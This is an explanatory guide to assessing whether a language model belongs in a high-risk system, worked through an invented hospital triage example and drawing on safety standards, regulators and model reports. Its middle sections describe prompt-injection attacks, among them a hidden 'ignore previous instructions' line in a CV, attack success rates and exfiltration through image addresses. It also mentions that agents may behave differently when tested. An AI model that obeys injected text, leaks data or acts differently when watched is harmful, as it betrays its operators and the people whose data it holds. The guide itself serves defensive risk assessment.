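# Deciding Whether to Use a Language Model in a High-Risk System: Architecture, Residual Risk and the Absence of a Failsafe

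## The decision, and why a language model has no failsafe of its own

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, or calls to other software, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. LLMs draft letters, sort correspondence, write code and operate other programs. Some organisations also want to use them in high-risk systems, whose failure can cause death, injury, loss of an essential service, or serious and irreversible loss to people. Someone has to decide whether the model belongs in such a system, what role it should have, and what must be built around it.

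Engineers work out how most safety-critical machinery can break and arrange for it to break harmlessly. Nobody knows how to do that with an LLM alone. The decision whether to use one therefore depends on the rest of the system and on how much risk remains once every safeguard is in place.

### Harm, hazards and safe states

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. ISO/IEC assume that every product has some residual risk, and they define safety as freedom from intolerable risk rather than from all risk.

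The same guide defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. This definition is so broad that it is hard to apply to software, because wrong information on a screen does not injure anyone directly. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, written for makers of medical devices, treats wrong information as one element in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard. For LLMs, a narrower definition works better, in which a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm.

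Suppose a hospital group gets 200,000 messages a year from patients, 2,000 (1%) of them urgent. (The group and all figures about it are invented.) If software labels a message about chest pain as routine, the wrong label is a cause, the hazard is the urgent message sitting in the routine queue, and the harm is the heart attack that nobody treats in time.

The group is weighing two versions of an LLM system for these messages. In version A, the model labels each message urgent or routine and drafts a reply for a nurse. In version B, the model also sends the routine replies and renews prescriptions itself. Version B is therefore an agent, meaning an LLM connected to tools so that its output causes actions as well as text.

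A safe state is a condition in which the system does no harm while it is faulty or switched off. A failsafe is a mechanism that brings the system to a safe state when part of it fails. In the classic example, from railway signalling, a current runs through the rails to a relay, and the signal can show green only while the current holds the relay up. A train on that stretch of track diverts the current, the relay drops under its own weight, and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a loss of power to the relay has the same effect. Trains then stop without anyone having to notice the fault, and a stopped train is nearly always safe.

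The signal's designers had several advantages. They could list every correct response of the relay, and the relay would respond the same way each time. The faults they worried about most caused a loss of current, and nothing a passenger wrote could change the circuit.

### What an LLM lacks

An LLM starts from one long sequence of tokens, which in the hospital's case would contain the hospital's instructions, the patient's message and perhaps part of the medical record. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, often with an element of chance, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. Many current models generate a long stretch of working text this way before the answer. In an agent, other software treats output in a certain format as a command, such as a request to renew a prescription, so a mistake in the text can cause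 a wrong action.

Nobody can write a full specification for this process. The hospital can describe "urgent" with guidance and examples, but its own staff will still disagree about a man who complains for three paragraphs about parking and then mentions that his left arm feels heavy. Without a complete account of correct behaviour, testers can only sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes, for example, a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of very hard hacking tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, yet OpenAI warned that this result does not establish how Astra would behave in real-world settings. Nurses have no full specification either, but hospitals have had a long time to learn how nurses go wrong, and a whole shift of nurses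 seldom makes the same odd mistake on the same day, whereas a single model that reads every message can repeat its mistake across many of them.

A language model's behaviour is also unpredictable, only partly because its output involves chance. The customer often does not control which model answers. In one set of tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, safety filters passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Anthropic also reports that even a specialist security company, Gray Swan, mislabelled some of its earlier test results because a default setting had changed and models were producing working text when they were supposed to answer without it.

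A relay drops out when it loses current, but an LLM has no comparable fault state. Its wrong answers arrive in the same fluent prose and the same format as its right ones. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and counted the final answers that failed to mention this. Astra's failure rate was a tenth of its predecessor's, but users still get no warning in the remaining cases. Deliberate attacks can also make an agent carry out a harmful action without leaving any clue in the reply that the user reads. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026), from AI companies and government institutes in the US and UK, studied such attacks. In version A, the nurse would see the word "routine" and a courteous draft, with no sign that anything was wrong.

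The last gap is that nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data. The hospital's instructions and the patient's message reach the model as tokens in one sequence.

### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, explained why this matters in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its operator. His example is a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so.

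Security professionals tend to see this as a new form of SQL injection, a website weakness that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever the visitor typed into its command. If the command is "find the patient with this surname", a visitor can type a surname, the punctuation that closes the field, and a command to delete every record, and the database runs both commands.

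Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database determines what the command does before the blank is filled. Whatever the visitor types is then treated as a surname, so if it contains a deletion command, it matches no patient and nothing is deleted. The fix is complete because a database engine handles commands and values as different kinds of thing, and the programmer only has to keep them apart.

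An LLM has no separate place for data in its input. David C argues that the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, mark the untrusted part of the input, or scan it for attacks. He regards all of these as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

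He therefore compares the LLM instead to a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges (permissions to read, change or trigger things) that an attacker with low privileges tricks into acting for him. In ordinary software, developers can fix this, for instance by checking each request against the rights of the person behind it. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because it computes its request from everybody's text at once, leaving no reliable record of whose words produced it.

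Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who can get text into the model's input can use any tool the model can use. They should limit the model's privileges and use ordinary non-LLM software to constrain its actions. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, or that there is a good chance of this, which is more careful than some of the coverage of his argument. He is right to hedge, because his reasoning is not a proof. A model with no built-in border between data and instructions could still, after enough training, behave almost always as if it had one. But his reasoning does establish that nobody can currently offer the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries offer against SQL injection. His worry about repeating the history of SQL injection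 also stands. Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection had a complete fix, but attacks still peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

### How often injection works now

Models have improved a great deal since that post. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported the strongest evidence for this view: no successful attack in 129 browser test scenarios. Two months earlier, 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 had succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked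 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

The best comparison across companies uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, built from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Gray Swan kept about 1,800 that worked well across several models. These are the September 2026 results, as the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
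|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks, so small differences between their results mean little. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on a single attempt. Anthropic has since replaced that model and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

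This is striking compared with older results. On a different Gray Swan test, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a 33.6% attack success rate within ten attempts for the most resistant model at the time. A hospital that rejected LLMs because of figures like those should reconsider.

But the rates depend heavily on who is attacking. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, most likely because the September figures included 670 new attacks. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40, and in 18 when Anthropic switched on detectors for injected text. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since real attackers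 rarely get to practise on the exact system or try 200 times unnoticed. That is fair for most targets, but less reassuring for a hospital whose message form is open to anyone who registers as a patient.

Attackers are improving too. OpenAI's *Unlocking self improvement GPT-Red* describes an automated attacker that succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. PromptArmor, a security vendor with an obvious commercial interest in the finding, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed against frontier models from every provider.

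The hospital should not multiply a figure like 0.1% by 200,000 messages and expect 200 hijackings a year, because the rate applies to skilled attacks and almost no patient message contains one. With the newer models, a casual prankster who pastes in a trick from the internet probably poses very little danger now, and that can be a good reason to change the decision on a low-stakes use from "no" to "yes".

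A low success rate per attempt gives less protection against a determined attacker, who can choose how often to try. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker can also reuse wording that works, and Anthropic points out that one malicious email can compromise every agent that summarises it. Such failures therefore come in batches, unlike those of worn-out relays. A low success rate also does not limit the damage from a successful attack. For this reason, Willison (2026), commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, accepts that training has made attacks much harder but still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

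Injection is only one cause of model errors. A model that no attacker could hijack might still wrongly file the case of the man with the heavy arm under parking.

### Two meanings of "no failsafe"

People who say that an LLM has no failsafe may mean that nobody can remove all of the model's faults, which everything above supports. They may also mean that the process around the model has no safe state to return to. People often treat these as one claim, but the missing safe state is the harder problem.

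Unreliable parts are common in engineering. A railway can tolerate dead batteries and broken wires because it can always fall back on a red signal and a stopped train. If a process has a similar safe state, an organisation can use a fairly unreliable model in it, provided that something other than the model can detect trouble and stop the work in time. This arrangement adds delay and labour.

Some processes, like the flight of an aircraft, cannot stop when a fault occurs. Even if the operators detected every fault, they would still need a second way of doing the same work, ready to take over at once. It could not be another copy of the same model, since that would probably share the fault. A better model makes faults rarer, but only a change to the process can create a safe state, by adding staff, spare capacity or time. The NCSC's warning about systems that cannot tolerate the remaining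 risk therefore applies most strongly to processes that cannot stop.

The hospital group can switch the model off and let nurses read the messages, but this is safe only if enough nurses are available to read them promptly. The group gets about 550 messages a day, five or six of them urgent, so an unread queue is a safe state for perhaps an hour, and certainly not for a weekend. At three minutes a message, reading everything by hand takes about 27 hours of nursing time a day. Version A keeps nurses working on the messages, so the group could probably find most of those hours. Version B is meant largely to free the nurses for other work. If it runs well for two years, the group will have moved them to other wards and lost its safe state without anyone deciding to give it up.

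Switching the system off also doesn't undo what it has already done. Under version A, a nurse can still discard a bad draft that has not been sent. Under version B, the patient may already have read the reply telling her to wait, and the pharmacy may already have handed over the tablets.

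## First screening: what role the model would play and which roles are ruled out

Some proposals should end before anyone tests a model. A first screening needs only a few people who know the work, and it has five steps:

1. State the task in a sentence that does not mention AI.
2. Ask whether a simpler technology would do it.
3. Name the model's role: it may draft, advise, decide or act.
4. Name the worst credible consequence of a wrong output.
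5. Compare the role and the consequence with what standards bodies, government agencies and the law accept.

The hospital group's task is to get each urgent message to a nurse in time and to answer the others.

People easily skip the second step when they already have a budget for AI. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and traffic. The guidance tells operators to check first whether an established capability meets the need. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six agencies including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), goes further and points out that cutting back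 or abolishing a low-value process may carry less risk than giving it to an agent.

Using an LLM for most of the prescription renewals in version B would be hard to justify at this step. A patient can pick a medicine from a list of her current ones, and ordinary software can check the dose, the date of the last supply and whether a doctor's review is overdue. An LLM helps only when patients ask for tablets in a message about something else. There is a stronger case for using one to sort the messages. A form could ask every patient about chest pain, but the man with the heavy arm might well tick "no", and an LLM could pick up the symptom from his free-text description.

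A system usually has several roles, and its sponsors tend to name the least consequential one. Version A looks like a drafting tool with a nurse in charge. The model drafts replies, but it also decides the order in which messages are read, because its label determines how long each one waits.

A consequence is credible if someone can describe, step by step, how it would come about, even if it is unlikely. This step is easy to get wrong, as the nine agencies' own worked example shows. They imagine an organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. They leave out the worse case, in which the AI misses a failing part, staff have relaxed their inspections because they trust the forecast, and the generator breaks down without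 warning. The agencies warn about this kind of overreliance elsewhere in the same guidance. For both versions of the hospital system, the worst credible consequence is a death.

### Distance from the safety function

In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazardous event threatens. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), classifies AI use into six usage levels, based on how close the AI comes to such a function.

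| Usage level | Position of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically |
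| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it by segregation and control of its behaviour |

An LLM that helps engineers write code for a shutdown controller would be at level B1 or B2. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. AI can be at level D if it runs in a sandbox, which isolates a program from everything around it.

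ISO/IEC combine the usage level with a technology class. Engineers first choose the properties that the application needs, such as predictable behaviour, and then ask whether known methods can achieve them. AI is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. As Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, existing techniques cover Class II only in part and do not work for Class III.

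The class matters most at level A1, where a wrong output can defeat the protection directly. A Class I component can follow existing standards there. A Class II component needs extra measures to fill the gaps. For a Class III component, engineers have no recognised way of showing that it is safe enough. At level D the class hardly matters, because existing risk-reduction measures protect people from whatever the AI does.

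A general-purpose LLM that performs a safety function almost certainly belongs in Class III, because it has no full specification and its buyers cannot review how the provider trained it. One could argue for Class II when the organisation fixes the model version, limits the output to two labels and knows what kind of messages to expect, since it can then measure an error rate. That argument is weak wherever strangers can supply the text, because an error rate measured on honest messages is a poor predictor of how the model will handle messages written to deceive it.

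The levels are harder to apply than they look. Flehmig and colleagues designed a non-LLM AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. It estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional controller shuts everything down when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The designers place their AI at level D because the shutdown does not depend on it. Level C seems to fit better, because the forecasts are supposed to make shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An operator who trusts a reassuring forecast may also wait longer to act, although the automatic shutdown would still work.

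TR 5469 covers electronic systems that protect people from equipment, so it applies to a hospital inbox only by analogy. The inbox's closest equivalent to a safety function is getting urgent messages to a nurse in time. By that analogy, Version B is at level A1, because the model can answer and close a message that no nurse has read. Version A is also at A1 if its label determines the order in which nurses read messages. It would be closer to level C if nurses read every message in order of arrival and the model could only move messages forward. Even then, many false alarms could delay an urgent message that the model hadn't flagged.

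### IEC 61508 and the unfinished standards

TR 5469 gives advice, while the main standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding), which depend on how severe and how probable the possible damage is. In a table of software techniques, the current edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) explains, the table makes no recommendation for or against it.

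Experts disagree about how broadly this entry applies. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read it as a near-ban on AI from SIL 2 upwards, noting that AI may compromise properties such as correctness against a specification, simplicity, predictability and testable design. They also find similar rules in standards for railways, process plants and machinery, and outright bans at the higher levels for nuclear power and aviation. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the entry covers only AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a control system after a failure, not AI that performs the control function itself.

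Braband and Schäbe's reading is closer to the wording, but this makes little practical difference for an LLM, which lacks the listed properties whatever job it does. Their own alternative is also demanding. They would let an AI component use up part of the system's allowance for dangerous random failures, but only after its developer had disclosed the model to an assessor, and LLM providers seldom disclose that much. Evidence from use would require about 3 million failure-free hours of operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand identical installations would take about four months to collect the first amount and 34 years to collect the second, while providers now replace their models within months.

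Two important new standards were still unpublished in early December 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of the general part of IEC 61508, was still in development after a vote that closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and until then the 2010 edition remains current. The other, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements. Flehmig and colleagues described it as a committee draft in October 2026, and ISO/IEC had closed comments on its third part in April.

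BSI, the British standards body, has published draft scopes for the new edition of IEC 61508. Under the draft for the general part, the standard would cover Class I, and Class II together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. That draft mentions Class III only in a note about the hardware that runs it. The draft for the software part mentions Class II and Class III together, but its wording is unclear. It would be unwise to assume yet that the new edition will exclude Class III, or to plan an LLM safety function in the hope that the new edition will allow it.

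Standards writers seem more willing to accept AI as a development aid. iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a catalogue entry for a draft amendment on railway software, lists uses such as drafting documentation and choosing which tests to run first, and emphasises software that is not safety-critical.

### Government guidance on OT and on agents

A table in the nine agencies' guidance on operational technology (OT) lists uses of AI by level of the Purdue Model, which divides an industrial network into levels from 0 to 5. Field devices such as sensors and valves are at level 0 and supply training data. The controllers at level 1 may run small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a safe state. At level 2, which supervises a single process, predictive models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert the operators. At level 3, which covers a whole site,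 AI can predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to staff. LLMs and agents first appear by name at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, in work such as improving workflows.

The agencies describe the roles in the table as typical or possible, which does not mean they permit them. Because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up plausible falsehoods, they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also advise operators to limit active control of OT by any AI without a human in the loop.

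"Almost certainly" allows for an exception, but an organisation that wants one has to explain why the agencies' reasons do not apply to it. The wording also leaves many other uses open. For example, an LLM at a water company could summarise maintenance logs that the plant's network has sent to the business network, without sending anything to the controllers that dose the chlorine. But if an engineer skips an inspection because of the summary, the model has influenced a safety decision, whatever network it runs on.

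The same reasoning applies to a hospital inbox, although it is not OT. Deciding that a message can wait is a safety decision in the ordinary sense, and the model would make that decision in both versions. Having the model draft a reply for a nurse to check is much easier to accept.

The agent guidance from May 2026 covers a wider range of organisations. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This rules out version B as proposed, because it handles medical records and its mistakes can kill. Version A has no tools that act on the world, so it does not fit the agencies' description of an agent, but a wrong label from it can do the same harm.

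An organisation cannot confine a model to low-risk work if the same model decides which work is low-risk. In version B, the hospital therefore could not comply by letting the agent answer only routine messages, because the model decides which messages are routine. If it wrongly labels the message from the man with the heavy arm as routine, it will also send him an answer about parking.

### Autonomy and impact

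Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, offer a more graded answer. They are engineers at FZI, a German research centre, and their LLM Risk Assessment Framework is a grid meant for companies that design complex products. One axis is the model's autonomy:

- At level 0 (assisted), it improves what the user has written.
- At level 1 (guided), it makes suggestions, and a person must approve each one.
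- At level 2 (supervised), it does defined tasks by itself while people monitor it.
- At level 3 (fully automated), it acts without human oversight.

The other axis is the impact of a wrong output. Impact is low if the consequences are minimal or reversible, medium if errors can spread indirectly into later work, and high if the model directly affects a system's behaviour or uses sensitive data. The two axes together determine whether the risk is minimal, low, medium or high. In one of their examples, a tool checks engineering requirements and proposes better wording, which an engineer must approve. Guided autonomy and medium impact make this low risk. In another, a system tells people without legal training whether a law applies to their situation. These users cannot check the answer and nobody else does, so the system counts as full automation, which combined with high impact makes it high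 risk.

Otten and colleagues allow high-risk uses but ask for thorough validation, fallback mechanisms, technical limits on the model's actions and a structured assurance process. They also want human oversight to remain possible at all times, which is hard to reconcile with level 3, defined as having no oversight. For the legal tool, they suggest that an expert may have to check the answers. That would lower the tool's autonomy, so in practice their advice for high-risk uses at level 3 is to make the model less autonomous.

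Version B belongs in that corner. Version A has high impact because it uses patients' records and influences their care. Its drafts are at level 1, but its labels are nearer level 2 because they take effect before anyone approves them. Going by the authors' descriptions, version A is probably a medium risk.

The grid is quick to use, but it doesn't account for the volume of messages. Otten and colleagues compare its axes to severity and controllability in car safety assessments. They treat exposure, the third factor in those assessments, as a matter of how widely an organisation uses the model. A clinic with ten messages a week and a hospital group with 200,000 a year therefore get the same colour. Otten and colleagues also say the framework still needs validation, so a company should not treat a yellow square as evidence of safety.

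*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets out a scheme that accepts more autonomy, with five levels numbered from 0. At level 3, a system carries out acts of low or moderate criticality and passes everything outside its domain to people, and the organisation must have enough staff to handle those cases. At level 4, it may also carry out highly critical acts within a bounded domain, provided every act meets a rule on reversibility. Version B would have trouble meeting that condition, since nobody can take back a reply that a patient has read.

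### Two legal gates

The schemes described so far are advice, or standards that an organisation may choose or agree to follow. But the law can stop a project whatever its engineers conclude. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a small number of uses and attaches duties to a larger group it calls high-risk. Despite the name, high-risk uses are legal if the provider and the organisation using the system meet their duties. Sovrano and Masetti noticed this in the 2021 proposal, and expected the Act to open the way for AI in infrastructure where IEC 61508 had kept it out.

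A system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under certain EU laws, including the one on medical devices. Or it may have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components used in managing road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. A provider can claim an exemption for some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. A message sorter built to recognise medical urgency could qualify as high-risk in both ways, and having a nurse send the replies would not by itself take version A out of the high-risk category.

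As adopted, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Annex III duties and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should check the current consolidated text before planning around these dates. A project that takes two years to build will probably have to comply whichever dates apply, including with the Act's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

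In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has applied to federal agencies since April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then follow minimum practices, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must stop it. The memorandum would not bind a private hospital group, but it would bind a federal veterans' hospital, where the model's label would very likely be a principal basis for deciding which patient a nurse reads about first.

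The first screening should take the duty to stop into account, because an agency can obey that duty safely only if it keeps another way to do the work without the system. Version B would gradually remove that alternative.

### Where the schemes disagree

The two versions come out as follows, with the engineering and OT schemes applied by analogy.

| Scheme | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | A1 if the label sets the queue, nearer C if it can only move messages forward | A1 |
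| OT guidance | Drafts acceptable, labels not | Ruled out |
| Agent guidance | Not covered, because the model has no tools | Ruled out |
| LLM Risk Assessment Framework | Probably medium risk | High risk, allowed with strong assurance |
| AAM/5C | Level 2, where people decide | Level 4, if every act is reversible |
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk, allowed with duties | Probably high-risk, allowed with duties |
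| OMB M-25-21, for a federal hospital | Probably high-impact, allowed with minimum practices | High-impact, allowed with minimum practices |

The sharpest disagreement is about version B, which the six agencies would rule out and Otten and colleagues would allow with enough evidence. The schemes also differ on whether version A is much safer than version B. The agent guidance separates the two by whether the model has tools. TR 5469 can put them at the same level, because a wrong label can defeat the protection even if the model has no tools. TR 5469's approach is better for a hospital, because a patient whose message waits all weekend is in the same danger whether or not the model could also send email.

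The hospital group should therefore reject version B as proposed. It can keep version B in later steps, but only to find out what would have to change. Version A can go forward, with its queue marked as the part most likely to cause a death.

Advice to keep models away from high-risk work can itself lead to deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nurses now reach 100 of the 2,000 urgent messages too late each year. With version A, the model would put 40 in the wrong queue, and nurses would reach all the others in time. Rejecting the model because it makes 40 dangerous mistakes would leave 60 more patients a year waiting too long. Sovrano and Masetti similarly complain that IEC 61508 has held back uses of AI that could save energy. Models have also improved quickly, so advice based on last year's failures may keep out systems that now do better than overworked staff.

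Better models only partly address the six agencies' reasons for the limit. Agents inherit the weaknesses of LLMs, including prompt injection, although that risk has fallen. Every tool, data source and memory store also gives attackers another way in, and one error can spread through a chain of steps before anyone notices. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during tests, which weakens the evidence for their reliability, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature, which a better model does not change. But these are security agencies, and their case concentrates on what agents might do wrong, without weighing it against the harm to patients whom nobody reaches in time.

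The objection succeeds against a blanket refusal to use LLMs in hospitals. It is a much weaker argument for version B, because the 60 patients benefit from having a nurse read their messages sooner, and version A can achieve that without letting the model send anything. Version B's advantage over version A is that it saves nursing time. That time could also save lives on the wards, but the group would have to show how nurses spend it and compare the gain with the harm from messages that no nurse ever reads.

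It could also try an agent on tasks that patients select themselves, such as using a form with fixed choices to move an appointment. The patient then sorts the request instead of the model. The form should not have a comments box, because someone will use it to report a symptom.

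## Mapping data flows, privileges and trust boundaries

The first screening works from a short description of the system. To find out how either version could hurt someone, the hospital group needs a map of where the model's text comes from, what its output can trigger and who controls each part. The map has to show trust boundaries, which are lines across which data or requests come from a party with different rights or reliability. Drawing it takes six steps:

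1. Write down the operating limits: who may use the system, with what inputs, under what conditions and with what outputs.
2. Draw every component, with an arrow for each way that text or commands can move between them.
3. Mark each source of text with everyone who can write to it.
4. Mark each tool with the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to it.
5. Draw the trust boundaries.
6. List every path from an untrusted source to a privileged tool.

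### Operating limits

Engineers who build self-driving cars start by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wants developers to do the same for other AI systems, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks of them all. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. A hospital that has assessed a model for sorting messages therefore needs a new assessment if it also wants the model to summarise test results.

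Khlaaf's list of what to record covers the application, the people involved, the ways into the system, the assets that need protection, and characteristics such as age, language and disability, since harm from AI often falls on particular groups. The people include any human in the loop. Organisations often add one without defining that person's role, and she argues that this hides risks.

Version A might have the following limits, which are all invented. Adult patients may send typed messages in English of up to 3,000 characters, without attachments. The model runs only while at least three nurses are on duty to read messages. It may output one of two labels and a plain-text draft without links.

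Each limit needs something to enforce it. The form can reject attachments and count characters, and software can check the rota. But a mother who writes about her baby from her own account passes every check. The form could ask whom the message is about, though some parents will skip the question. The group should record these gaps, because messages outside the limits will still arrive and somebody has to decide what happens to them.

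### Marking sources and tools

In the third step, people should mark each source with everyone who could write to it, but they tend to include only those who normally do. Patients normally use the message form, but anyone with a patient's password can use it too. The medical record contains letters from outside clinics and questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, even though it looks internal.

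David C advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, so the mark for each tool should not depend on the hospital's instructions to the model. Suppose version B's renewal tool accepts a patient number and the name of a medicine. Even if the hospital tells the model to renew medicines only for the person who wrote the message, the mark should read "renew any medicine for any patient", because the tool would accept that request.

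The risk a tool poses depends on the privileges of the agent using it as well as on the tool's own powers. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example in which an organisation uses an agent to handle purchase approvals and correspondence with vendors. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all the agent's privileges. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's identity.

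The agencies do not say what the tool was for, but suppose it looked up exchange rates. Its answers go back into the model's input, so whoever controls the tool can add instructions to them. A map that marked tools only by their own powers would miss this risk, because looking up an exchange rate can do little damage in itself. Every tool that returns text is therefore also a source of input, and it needs a second mark on the map to show who can write to its answers.

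For each tool, the map should also record who the agent is acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. In the procurement case, the finance system could confirm that the request came from the agent, but not that anyone entitled to approve the payment had asked for it.

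The last step, which is tedious but mechanical, is to follow the arrows from each source that an untrusted party can write to and list every path to a tool that could do serious damage. With an LLM, the list grows quickly because text from every source enters the model through the same input, so every source can reach every tool unless something outside the model blocks the path. Five sources and four tools make 20 paths, and a fifth tool adds five more, even if the organisation wants it for only one purpose.

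### Three rules for reading the map

Three rules of thumb help to identify the dangerous paths. One is that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should have only tools that the organisation would give a stranger. David C takes this rule from an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection".

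If the text comes from several parties, the least trusted one determines the model's level of privilege. Sometimes no party is clearly the least trusted, because each has rights that the others lack. For example, a patient may read her own record, while an outside clinic may add letters to it. The cautious approach is to give the model only the rights that all the parties share.

This rule is strict and quick to apply, but it depends on the sources being marked correctly. It also lets the model do anything the party could do itself. A patient is allowed to cancel her own appointment, so the rule would not stop the model from cancelling it by mistake.

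*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant instructions for the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

The channel through which data can leave is easy to overlook. If the agent can load an image from the web, an attacker can have it request an image whose address contains the stolen data, which sends the data to the attacker's server. A link that the user clicks can send data out in the same way. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found attacks of this kind, and says the vendors usually fixed them by closing the outward channel. His rule deals only with theft, and an agent can delete a record or double a dose without any outward channel.

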